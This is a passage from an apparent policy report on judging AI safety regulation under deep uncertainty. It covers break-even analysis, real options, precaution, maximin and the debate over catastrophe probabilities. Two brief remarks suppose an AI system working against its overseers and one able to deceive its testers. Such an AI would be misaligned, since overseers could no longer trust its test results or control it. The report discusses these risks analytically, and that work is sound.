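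Insurers need to know where a bomb explodes to estimate the damage, but the probability of an explosion at that exact place and time is practically zero, so each scenario has to stand for a whole class of events. If an attack of this type had a 0.01 percent yearly chance in each of 50 cities, the total would be about 0.5 percent, and an analyst who included only Atlanta would miss 98 percent of the risk. Classes that are too broad can overlap, which leads to double counting. An agency that listed both "attack on a power grid" and "AI-assisted cyberattack" could count an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid twice.

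Publishing scenarios might change which disasters occur. Carpenter and colleagues note that malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and that an AI system working against its overseers might choose a harm the overseers had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret. An agency that relied on secret scenarios in its impact assessment would have trouble defending the result in court, because companies challenging the rule would want to see them.

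## Break-even analysis when the probability is unknown

Agencies can use break-even analysis when officials do not trust the probabilities from surveys, forecasts or risk models. An analyst calculates how much a rule must reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its costs, and officials then judge whether the rule could achieve that reduction.

### The threshold for the testing rule

If preventing one kind of event is the rule's only benefit, the formula is:

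required yearly risk reduction = yearly cost ÷ value of harm

The testing rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the event by 0.25 percentage points ($500 million ÷ $200 billion), which is the same as preventing one such event every 400 years on average. If the event has a 1 percent yearly chance of happening without the rule, testing must remove a quarter of the risk to break even. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the rule can't break even, because even eliminating the risk would save just $200 million a year on average.

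| Harm per event | Required yearly reduction | Events the rule must prevent | Share of a 1% baseline | Share of a 0.1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 points | One every 2 years | Impossible | Impossible |
| $20 billion | 2.5 points | One every 40 years | Impossible | Impossible |
| $50 billion | 1 point | One every 100 years | 100% | Impossible |
| $200 billion | 0.25 points | One every 400 years | 25% | Impossible |
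| $1 trillion | 0.05 points | One every 2,000 years | 5% | 50% |
| $10 trillion | 0.005 points | One every 20,000 years | 0.5% | 5% |

The break-even threshold sometimes shows whether a rule is justified even though nobody knows the probability. Suppose experts all put the baseline between 0.5 and 2 percent a year and think testing would remove 10 to 30 percent of it. The risk reduction is then between 0.05 and 0.6 percentage points. If the event would do $2 trillion of harm, the rule breaks even at a reduction of 0.025 points, so it is justified on every expert's figures. If the harm would be $20 billion, the threshold is 2.5 points, which is more than any expert expects. At $200 billion the threshold is 0.25 points, which is within the range, so the result depends on whose estimates are used.

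An analyst can also solve for the baseline probability of the disaster. If the tests reach 80 percent of the risk and remove at most half of that, they remove at most 40 percent of the total. The rule then breaks even only if the baseline is at least 0.625 percent a year, or one event every 160 years. Officials may find it easier to discuss whether such a disaster is that likely than to estimate the rule's effect directly.

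A rule's other costs and benefits change how much it must reduce the probability of disaster to break even. In an earlier example, delaying new AI models by a week cost $300 million a year. Including that cost would raise the testing rule's total to $800 million and the required reduction to 0.4 percentage points. A rule requiring hospitals and utilities to keep tested backups might also cost $500 million, but if it saved $400 million a year in ordinary outages, preventing the disaster would have to cover only the other $100 million, and the required reduction would be 0.05 percentage points.

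### What Circular A-4 asks for

The 2003 Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, when effects that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. The agency calculates how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. It should also say which unquantified effects matter most, and why.

The legal basis for break-even analysis is Executive Order 12866. As the White House's *Circular A-4* (2023) notes, the order calls for "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, even where some are hard to quantify. A break-even figure can support that determination by showing how much harm a rule would have to prevent to offset a published net loss.

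Break-even analysis works best when officials know the baseline. In 2012 the Justice Department issued standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons and jails, at a cost of about $470 million a year, close to the cost of the testing rule. It calculated that the standards would break even if they spared about 1,700 people a year. It also estimated that more than 200,000 people a year were victims, so preventing less than 1 percent of the abuse would be enough to break even. A reader can reasonably judge whether better training and supervision would do that. For an AI disaster, the reader knows the required reduction in risk but not the baseline risk.

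### Homeland security rules after 2001

When US agencies wrote security rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001, they could often estimate what a rule would cost travelers and businesses. They could not reliably estimate the probability of an attack, because attacks were rare, attackers adapted to new defenses, and much of the evidence was secret. Agencies often listed several sizes of attack and calculated how often the rule would have to prevent each one for its benefits to equal its costs.

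One of these rules, the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, required Americans and Canadians entering the United States by land to show a passport or another approved document. Previously, many had only declared their citizenship aloud. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), Willis and LaTourrette of RAND calculated what the land part of the rule had to achieve to break even. Using a commercial model from the insurance industry, they estimated the expected loss from terrorism in the United States at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value given to deaths and injuries.

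| Expected terrorism loss | Share the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| Half the model's estimate | 14% to 26% |
| The model's estimate | 7% to 13% |
| Twice the model's estimate | 3.5% to 6.6% |

These figures imply a cost of roughly $350 million a year. The required share is more demanding than it looks because it is a share of all terrorism in the country, including attacks by people who were born there or arrived by air. If terrorists who would cross a land border with weak documents accounted for a fifth of the expected loss, the rule would have to remove 35 to 65 percent of that fifth. Willis and LaTourrette also needed an insurer's model to turn a dollar threshold into a percentage, so they still relied on an estimate of the probability. A similar calculation for AI would need the kind of model that SaferAI and the advocates of insurers' scenario pricing are trying to build.

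Break-even analysis can also count against a security measure. In 2011 Stewart and Mueller applied it to the full-body scanners the Transportation Security Administration was installing at airports. They expected the cost to reach $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that an attack on an airliner would cause $2 billion to $50 billion in losses and that the scanners would reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent. On average, the scanners would pay for themselves only if terrorists would otherwise mount more than one attack every two years from US airports. The two best-known attempts to bomb an airliner in the preceding decade, with explosives hidden in a shoe and in underwear, both began at European airports.

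The scanner calculation gave the agency something specific to dispute. Officials who wanted the scanners could argue that the machines removed much more than 10 percent of the risk, or deterred attacks nobody ever saw. Either argument would need evidence about the scanners themselves, not just a general statement about the horror of terrorism.

### RAND's applications to AI

In October 2025 Jackson and Frelinger extended this reasoning to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. They explore, in the words of RAND's summary, "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Their scenarios draw on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, according to Jackson's later paper. Even the largest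 scenario would fall well below a national catastrophe.

A testing rule that costs $500 million a year would struggle to break even by preventing incidents of this size. It would have to prevent 50 a year if each cost $10 million, or one every two years if each cost $1 billion. Incidents that frequent leave records, so after a few years officials could check whether there were fewer of them.

The calculation also differs between prevention and response, because a response program may work whatever the cause. Suppose an emergency program costs $500 million a year and would cut the damage from a $200 billion infrastructure failure by a fifth, or $40 billion. It breaks even if such failures have a 1.25 percent yearly chance. If AI causes them with a probability of only 0.5 percent, the program costs more than it saves when judged on AI risk alone. If storms, ordinary software faults and hostile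 states add another 1.5 percent, the total is 2 percent and the program saves an expected $800 million a year, well above its cost. Jackson favors building this kind of resilience at every level from individuals to the national government, drawing on civil defense and on preparations for terrorism after 2001.

In March 2026, RAND applied the method to a major national investment in research to make AI more trustworthy. RAND examined whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary on Society Speaks' public discussion page, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026).

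Research differs from a testing rule because the government pays first and the benefit comes later, if at all. Suppose the government spends $10 billion at the start, about the value of 700 deaths at the current VSL. Against the $200 billion event, and at a 3 percent discount rate, the research would have to lower the yearly probability by:

- 0.59 percentage points, if the results start to help within a year and stay useful for ten years
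- 0.68 points, if they stay useful for ten years but arrive five years later
- 0.26 points, if they start to help within a year and stay useful for thirty years

The first two figures are more than half of a 1 percent baseline, which is a lot to expect from research alone. The third is much easier to reach, but safety methods designed for today's AI systems may not work on those of 2056.

The research could also pay for itself without preventing any disaster, by making AI more trustworthy, because hospitals, banks and other cautious users might then adopt it sooner. If AI eventually raises US output by 5 percent, or $1.55 trillion a year, increasing that gain by 0.65 percent for a single year would cover the $10 billion. Because the required improvement is so small, the investment seems quite easy to justify on economic grounds, provided the research does speed up adoption and companies would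 not have funded it themselves.

### Who judges whether the threshold is reachable

The usual complaint about break-even analysis is that it only shifts the guess from the analyst to the official who reads the analysis. The agency no longer has to state a probability, but an official who reads that the rule must lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points to break even still has to judge whether it will. That official may know less than the analyst and can keep the reasoning private. Two officials with opposite views of AI can read the same threshold and each conclude that it supports their view.

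Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), particularly where an agency can set an upper or lower limit on the missing number. Limits are often easier to agree on than a best estimate. Experts who disagree on the probability might all agree that the risk reduction is above 0.25 points, or that it is below. The agency could ask them that question and publish their reasons, which would make the judgment as open to criticism as a forecast.

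Existing research gives an agency some rough limits on how much a rule could reduce AI risk. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected the combined efforts of companies and governments to cut one risk of catastrophe by 44 percent. If the testing rule has to remove 25 percent of its baseline risk, it alone would have to achieve a reduction more than half as large. The harms differ, but the comparison suggests that 25 percent is ambitious.

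The break-even point also depends on how much harm each event does. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implied a yearly chance of about 3.8 percent for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If each event does $100 billion of damage, the testing rule breaks even by removing 13 percent of the risk. If each kills 50 people and does no other damage, even removing all of the risk would not cover the rule's cost. An agency that published only the 13 percent figure would still be guessing the severity, even if it appeared to avoid guessing the probability.

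Break-even analysis is also a poor way to choose between rules. Suppose the full testing rule costs $500 million a year, while a narrower version costs $100 million and needs a reduction of only 0.05 points to break even. If the narrower rule achieves 0.06 points, its net benefit is $20 million. If the full rule achieves 0.5 points, its net benefit is $500 million, even though its threshold is five times as high. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Redline of 2023 OMB Draft Circular A-4* shows that the 2003 circular identifies the most efficient alternative by its net benefits, which requires a money value for every benefit and cost. Without all those values, an agency can at least calculate a threshold for moving from each rule to the next more expensive one. Here, the full rule is worth the extra $400 million a year if it lowers the probability by at least 0.2 points more than the narrower rule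 does.

### Harms large enough to justify any cost

Because the value of the harm is in the denominator, an agency can make almost any rule pass by assuming a larger disaster. The earlier VSL table valued the deaths of all Americans at $4,290 trillion. At that value, the testing rule breaks even if it prevents one such event every 8.6 million years. A rule costing $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US output, would need to reduce the event's annual probability by only 0.023 percentage points. Few officials could say with confidence whether a rule would achieve so small a reduction.

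The best protection against choosing a disaster to fit the rule is to compare the required reduction in probability with the baseline probability of the same disaster. A disaster twenty thousand times larger than the $200 billion event may also be far less likely. The 2022 superforecasters' estimate puts the yearly probability of extinction at about 0.005 percent, and the testing rule would have to remove 0.23 percent of that risk to break even. If extinction would come from a system able to deceive its testers, even that reduction could be too much to expect. An agency would make such a choice much harder by showing the threshold for several sizes of harm, each with its own baseline.

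This protection requires a baseline, which is the number the method was supposed to avoid. It also becomes less useful as the figures shrink. People have some sense of whether a safety test might stop one attack in four, but hardly any of whether it would stop one in 400 or one in 40,000, and the decision on a costly rule could easily depend on that difference.

Even when the possible harm is very large, a program can fail a break-even test once its effect on the risk is estimated. At a VSL of $10 million, spending 1 percent of GDP for a year, or $310 billion, breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.0094 percentage points. Jones found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases considered, but the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Given a break-even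 figure, critics and supporters of a program would have to argue about how much particular safety measures lower the risk, which they can investigate.

### Several rules that claim the same disaster

Each security or AI rule can look reasonable alone even when the rules together would have to prevent more disasters than would otherwise happen to break even. Suppose five agencies each propose a $500 million rule against the $200 billion event, which has a 1 percent yearly chance. Each agency tells OIRA that its rule needs to reduce that chance by only 0.25 percentage points to break even. Together the rules need a reduction of 1.25 points, so at least one must have a net loss even if the five eliminate the entire 1 percent risk.

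Each rule the government adopts leaves less risk for the next one to remove, so the requirement becomes harder to meet. If every rule exactly breaks even, the first has to remove 25 percent of the risk, the second a third of what remains, the third half of what remains after that, and the fourth all of the rest. This problem arises even when the rules cost too little to cause the interactions that Martin and Pindyck describe between large catastrophe programs.

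In 2011, Mueller and Stewart applied break-even analysis to US homeland security spending as a whole. They calculated that the increase since 2001, about $75 billion a year, would be worthwhile only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise succeed, or more than four a day, each on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. Few people would defend the spending on those terms, although preventing a few much larger attacks could also justify it. An agency defending a single airport rule does not have to address the combined figure.

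OIRA could apply the same check to AI because it reviews rules from every agency. It could keep a running total of the risk reduction that earlier rules have claimed for each kind of disaster and require the next agency to start from the remaining risk. Rules that depend on one another would need a joint threshold. For example, one rule might require testing models for dangerous capabilities and another might require security against model theft, and neither would prevent much harm without the other. If each costs $500 million a year, together they must lower the probability of the $200 billion event by 0.5 percentage points, and the two agencies should claim that reduction only once.

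## Waiting, precaution and worst-case rules

Break-even analysis works only if officials can judge whether a regulation could plausibly reach its threshold. They may not be able to under deep uncertainty, when analysts can't agree on probabilities or can't list the possible outcomes. Economists and legal scholars have proposed other decision rules for these cases. Those rules need less information than a full cost-benefit analysis, but usually more than their supporters suggest.

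### What waiting is worth

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. Real options analysis applies this idea to other decisions, such as whether to build a factory now or wait until demand is clearer. Similarly, a government can adopt a rule now or keep the power to adopt it later.

Suppose a version of the testing rule makes developers spend $3 billion at the start on secure laboratories that have no other use. The rule would apply for two periods of five years. There is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $10 billion of harm in each period. Otherwise it prevents nothing. By the end of the first period, everyone will know which is true. Ignoring discounting, the choices are:

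- Adopt now: 20% × $20 billion − $3 billion = $1 billion
- Wait, and adopt only if the danger is real: 20% × ($10 billion − $3 billion) = $1.4 billion

The rule passes a cost-benefit test today, but waiting is worth $400 million more. Waiting gives up $2 billion of expected protection in the first period but offers an 80 percent chance of saving the $3 billion, which is worth $2.4 billion.

This calculation still requires an estimate of the probability that the danger is real. If that probability were above 23 percent, adopting the rule now would be better. The result also depends on whether the evidence arrives. If nobody learned anything in the first period, the government would face a $3 billion cost for $2 billion of expected benefit and would reject the rule, so waiting would be worth nothing. Waiting is the better choice only if the evidence has at least a 71 percent chance of arriving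 in time.

Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that the 2003 Circular A-4 lets an agency treat deferral as an explicit alternative when data are lacking, but warns that delay has costs too. The 2023 draft suggested analyzing some rules as options, particularly where effects were irreversible. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) welcomed the method but objected that the draft would apply it too narrowly.

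### Arguments for waiting and for preparing

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses real options to argue against early AI laws. On this view, the value of a new rule has to include any flexibility the government gains or loses by adopting it. Rinehart adds that AI would still be regulated during the wait, since consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already apply. For existential risks, Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention.

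That last claim holds only if someone can still stop the harm after detecting it. Suppose that in the first period developers release models that nobody can recall, so a later rule prevents only half of the second period's harm. Waiting is then worth 20% × ($5 billion − $3 billion), or $400 million, and adopting the rule now is better.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) draw a different conclusion from the same idea. They oppose strict rules for now, partly because governments predict technology badly and find rules hard to undo. But they want governments to start building the capacity to regulate, since hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years. Their argument assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be, and that a technology with major military uses will eventually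 need some government oversight.

The two-period example shows why preparation can be worth paying for. An unprepared government might lose half of the second period to hiring and drafting:

| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | $1.0 billion |
| Wait, and act at once if the danger is real | $1.4 billion |
| Wait unprepared, and lose half of the second period | $0.4 billion |
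| Spend $200 million on preparation, then wait | $1.2 billion |

Winter and Bullock go further, saying governments should spend almost without limit on keeping their options open. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on how much success would be worth. A $10 billion program with a 5 percent chance of success breaks even if success is worth $200 billion. For the program to be worth a thousand times its cost, success would have to be worth $200 trillion, more than six years of US output.

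Real options theory also implies that developers and governments should hesitate before deploying a technology this uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the United States and China are accelerating instead, and models their behavior as a race in which each side fears losing to the other. A government in such a race may value waiting much less than the two-period example suggests.

### Learning from use or from study

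Waiting brings information only if people can learn about a technology without using it, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for slow adoption depends on this assumption.

In Gans's model, a regulator chooses how much of the economy may use AI in each of two periods. AI brings a benefit but may also cause a larger harm. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

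Suppose full use of AI brings $1 billion of benefit per period, with a 30 percent chance that it also does $4 billion of harm per period. The expected harm is $1.2 billion, so a regulator who could learn nothing would not allow AI. If the first period of use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it, the first period has an expected loss of $200 million and the second has a 70 percent chance of a $1 billion gain. The total expected gain is $500 million, so the regulator should allow AI at once.

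A perfect laboratory study would be better still, because it would avoid the first-period loss and leave an expected gain of $700 million. An imperfect study is better than immediate use only if it detects at least 78 percent of harmful systems. For the testing rule, researchers could begin to estimate the detection rate by building dangerous capabilities into some models and counting how many of those models the tests detect.

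Gans compares the best level of first-period use with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

| How regulators learn | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster adoption | Slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
| From study before use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a regulator who expects the benefit to exceed the harm. With the same $1 billion benefit and $4 billion harm, and irreversible use, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 20 percent should initially allow use in about two-thirds of the economy instead of all of it. At 26 percent, the regulator should allow use in 47 percent of the economy instead of none, to learn about the harm. At 30 percent, the regulator should allow no use. These shares were calculated from the model's payoffs because some formulas in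 the January 2024 draft contain algebra errors.

Gans expects study to work best for products that behave the same in a laboratory as in the world, and less well where AI changes people's behavior. A short trial in schools might show that chatbots discourage students, but miss the gains from personal tutoring over several years. If the possible harm is catastrophic, learning from use may reveal the danger only once the catastrophe has happened.

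In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose a middle course in which a regulator either approves a system or first requires a test with a limited number of users. The regulator then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. More than 50 financial regulators already run similar "sandboxes", in which companies test products on a few customers under supervision. Such tests can reveal common harms but are unlikely to reveal rare ones. If one user in a million would cause a disaster with the system, a test with 10,000 users has only a 1 percent chance of including such a person.

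Regulators could also let companies proceed and make them pay for any damage. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that such liability often works better than early bans. But its model assumes that the harm is at most twice the size of a single step of technical progress. It also assumes that companies can pay for the harm, and a company that caused a $200 billion disaster might well go bankrupt before paying in full.

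### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that a government may act against a serious danger before scientists have fully established it. The principle has more than twenty versions, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares three:

| Version | When the government acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Damage could be serious or irreversible, and cost-effective measures exist | Not specified |
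| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | An activity threatens health or the environment | The activity's supporters bear the burden of proof |
| Super-strong (a 2002 formulation) | Damage could be significant, and its nature or likelihood is uncertain | Supporters must show that the damage will not occur |

The super-strong version of the precautionary principle would stop frontier AI development indefinitely, since no test can prove that a general-purpose system will never do serious damage. Winter and Bullock object that this version ignores the harm regulation can do. The EU uses a milder version that weighs the costs of both acting and not acting, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes this milder version.

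Kaivanto develops the weak version into a test that weighs two possible mistakes, stopping a safe technology and allowing a dangerous one. The government should step in if stopping a safe technology has a much lower expected cost than allowing a dangerous one, and let the technology spread if it has a much higher expected cost. In between, the government should monitor limited use. When the evidence can't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones at all, the middle range disappears and the government should avoid the mistake with the higher expected cost.

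Suppose that stopping a safe AI system would forgo $100 billion and allowing a dangerous one would do $2 trillion of harm. Without useful evidence from tests, the government should stop the system if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 4.8 percent. The principle therefore still requires a probability, though officials need only decide whether it is above or below that figure.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if courts accepted this, an agency would still have to work out which rule would reduce the risk, by how much and at what cost.

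### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, officials ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that maximin supports regulating AI now, because experts consider a catastrophe a real possibility even though nobody can calculate the risk precisely.

The rule gives a surprising answer when applied literally. Suppose a one-year ban on new frontier models would reduce output by $150 billion but rule out the $200 billion disaster for that year. The table shows each outcome relative to a year with no ban and no disaster.

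| Policy | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | −$200 billion |
| Testing rule | −$0.5 billion | −$200.5 billion |
| Ban | −$150 billion | −$150 billion |

Maximin selects the ban, which accepts a certain loss of $150 billion to avoid a possible loss of $200 billion. It ranks the testing rule last because tests can miss a dangerous model, and the country would then bear both the disaster and the cost of testing. Tokson thinks maximin justifies rules that reduce a catastrophic risk, but under maximin, making the worst outcome less likely does not count as a benefit.

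Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally a "terrible idea" for regulation but allows some exceptions, including cases where nobody can assign probabilities. In the 2024 article, Sunstein builds on work by the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner and concludes that maximin makes most sense when:

- the worst outcome of one policy is much worse than that of the other;
- the policies do not differ hugely in what people could gain from them;
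- avoiding the worst outcome does not impose extremely large losses.

The ban fails at least the last condition, and the testing rule does not improve the worst outcome. A better candidate for maximin would be a cheap measure that limits the damage, such as backup controls for power grids. If testing also led to safeguards that capped the loss at $120 billion, maximin would favor the testing rule over the ban. To apply maximin, an agency therefore needs research on how bad the worst credible disaster would be under each policy. Gardiner would consider only realistic threats, but as Sunstein notes, calling a threat unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability.

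Some economists object that maximin assumes unlimited risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty don't have. He takes more seriously the practical problem that a society facing twenty possible catastrophes could spend everything on eliminating the first and have nothing left for lesser dangers, even those with a 90 percent chance of happening.

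Regulation also has worst cases. Winter and Bullock point out that a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If a ban's worst outcome includes a pandemic that AI would have stopped, maximin could count against the ban. If the worst outcome is extinction with or without the ban, maximin favors neither option.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, favors a variant that averages each policy's best and worst outcomes, weighted by how pessimistic officials are. In the table, the ban ranks first if the worst outcome gets more than 75 percent of the weight, and having no rule ranks first if it gets less. The testing rule never ranks first, because its benefit is a lower probability of the worst outcome and this variant also ignores probabilities. The variant's main advantage is that officials have to state their pessimism as a number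 that others can criticize.

### Combining the approaches

Farber also describes robust decision making, a RAND method for finding a policy that works acceptably well in many possible futures. Analysts run a computer model with hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, identify the conditions under which a policy fails, redesign the policy and repeat. They might find that the testing rule fails wherever attackers can easily switch to open-weight models, and add a measure for those cases. The method needs a model of how AI risk responds to policy.

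*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) combines break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle. Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm from AI could be close to existential. But they would treat each rule as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon, and they want the government to monitor the effects and reopen decisions as evidence arrives.

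A staged rule is one way to do this. In the two-period example, suppose the government first requires $1.5 billion worth of laboratories to test the most dangerous models, which provides 80 percent of the full rule's benefit, and adds the rest only if the danger proves real. The expected net benefit is $1.8 billion, more than from adopting the whole rule at once or from waiting. Most of the advantage comes from testing the most dangerous models first, since the smaller rule would be worth $1.7 billion even if the government could never expand it.

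This example omits a drawback of flexibility. Rinehart acknowledges that a regulator's freedom to change course leaves companies uncertain about the rules. They may put off investments, including investments in safety, until they know what the final rules require. Gibson and Tang's approach would probably work better if the government announced in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or drop a rule.

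### Cost-effectiveness analysis

An agency can avoid putting a money value on the harm if someone else has already decided how much safety to require. It can then use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of different ways to reach a fixed target. The target might come from a law or from a limit on the probability of a particular disaster, an approach Farber discusses. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies should do both cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis for major rules that mainly protect health and safety. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 draft explained when agencies might use cost-effectiveness analysis instead of cost-benefit analysis, but that OMB removed this explanation from the final text.

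Suppose the target is to cut the yearly probability of an event that kills 10,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. Testing every frontier model would achieve this for $500 million a year, while narrower tests combined with screening of DNA orders would achieve it for $300 million. The agency should choose the second option, whatever value it places on a life. But it still needs the same estimates of risk reduction as before to know that both options reach the target.

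An agency could instead choose a target that engineers can measure, such as models refusing 99 percent of dangerous requests in a standard test. Researchers could then compare the cost of different safeguards quite reliably, but nobody knows how many deaths a higher refusal rate prevents.

Kaivanto points out that cost-effectiveness analysis also assumes that each unit of safety is worth the same, however much safety people already have, and that everyone values it equally. The first assumption is doubtful for very large risks because, as in Martin and Pindyck's examples, each further sacrifice hurts more.

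The method can't show whether the target is worth reaching, but it does give the cost of each death prevented. Reducing the risk of 10,000 deaths by 0.1 percentage points prevents ten expected deaths a year. The cheaper option therefore costs $30 million per death prevented, about twice the current American VSL, and would need substantial other benefits to pass a cost-benefit test.

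## Whether researchers should give regulators probabilities of catastrophe

Most methods for acting under deep uncertainty still need some idea of how likely a disaster is, or at least whether its probability is above a certain level. Researchers disagree on whether they should supply a probability. Some think a rough one with its uncertainty stated is better than none. Others think any probability for an unprecedented catastrophe is only a guess, and that governments should not restrict people based on it.

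### Past cases, theory and track records

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case against basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, or to forecasting as research. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, especially when the limits burden some people much more than others. A ban on releasing open-weight models, for example, would mostly hurt the companies and users who rely on them. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with past cases, a theory or a record of accuracy, but none of these works for extinction by AI.

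Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which records they use. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are probably right about extinction, but they also call the difference between car accidents and extinction a matter of degree, and an impact assessment often concerns something smaller than extinction. An analyst estimating the chance of a $200 billion cyberattack can start from past attacks and power failures, which are partial precedents.

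A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. But the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested model of either.

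The remaining basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's record. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

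Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, about 100,000 are enough, or only about 1,000 if every event asked about has a true probability below 1 percent. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates rare dangers by asking many questions about events such as bank failures and dam collapses. Forecasters' results on those questions might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe a successful election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

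They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave those aside because they think people who want to restrict others should have to justify their numbers.

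### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk, and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader who commented on the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

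The objection seems right as far as it goes. Preventing disasters is the testing rule's only benefit, so an agency that followed the advice would reject the rule, just as it would if it put the probability at zero. The essay also contains something close to an estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, had described a 15 percent chance of doom as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which implies an optimistic figure of roughly 0.015 percent. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. That comparison contains no probability, but someone who accepts it will expect a catastrophe to be unlikely.

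The disagreement is therefore partly political, because people can take a position on the testing rule without forecasting anything. They can reject it because they think the supporters of a restriction must prove their case, or support it because they think developers should have to show that their products are safe.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect unprecedented harms in particular. It quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's book as one of the calls for such a standard, and notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar language to delay regulation. It also cites the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, nine safe flights rule out only failure rates above about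 28 percent.

None of this makes a guessed probability more accurate, and Casper and colleagues don't defend one. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and disclose risks. An agency can justify such a rule more easily than a restriction, because it usually costs less and its benefit doesn't depend entirely on a disaster being likely.

### False precision

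False precision means stating a figure more exactly, or with more confidence, than the evidence supports. Suppose an agency asks five experts for the yearly probability of the $200 billion event, and they answer 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 4 percent. The average is 1.15 percent. If the testing rule removes 8 percent of the risk, its benefit is $184 million a year, far below its $500 million cost.

If the average benefit of $184 million is printed alone, it looks like a measurement that might be wrong by a few million. The individual experts' answers give benefits from $8 million to $640 million, and the rule passes the cost-benefit test at the highest figure. Rounding the average to $200 million would remove the unjustified digits, but it would still suggest more confidence than the experts' answers support.

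Surveying more experts doesn't help much either. With 5,000 experts who disagreed to the same extent, the agency would know their average opinion to within about 0.04 percentage points, but they could all share the same mistake.

### What happens to a number once it is out

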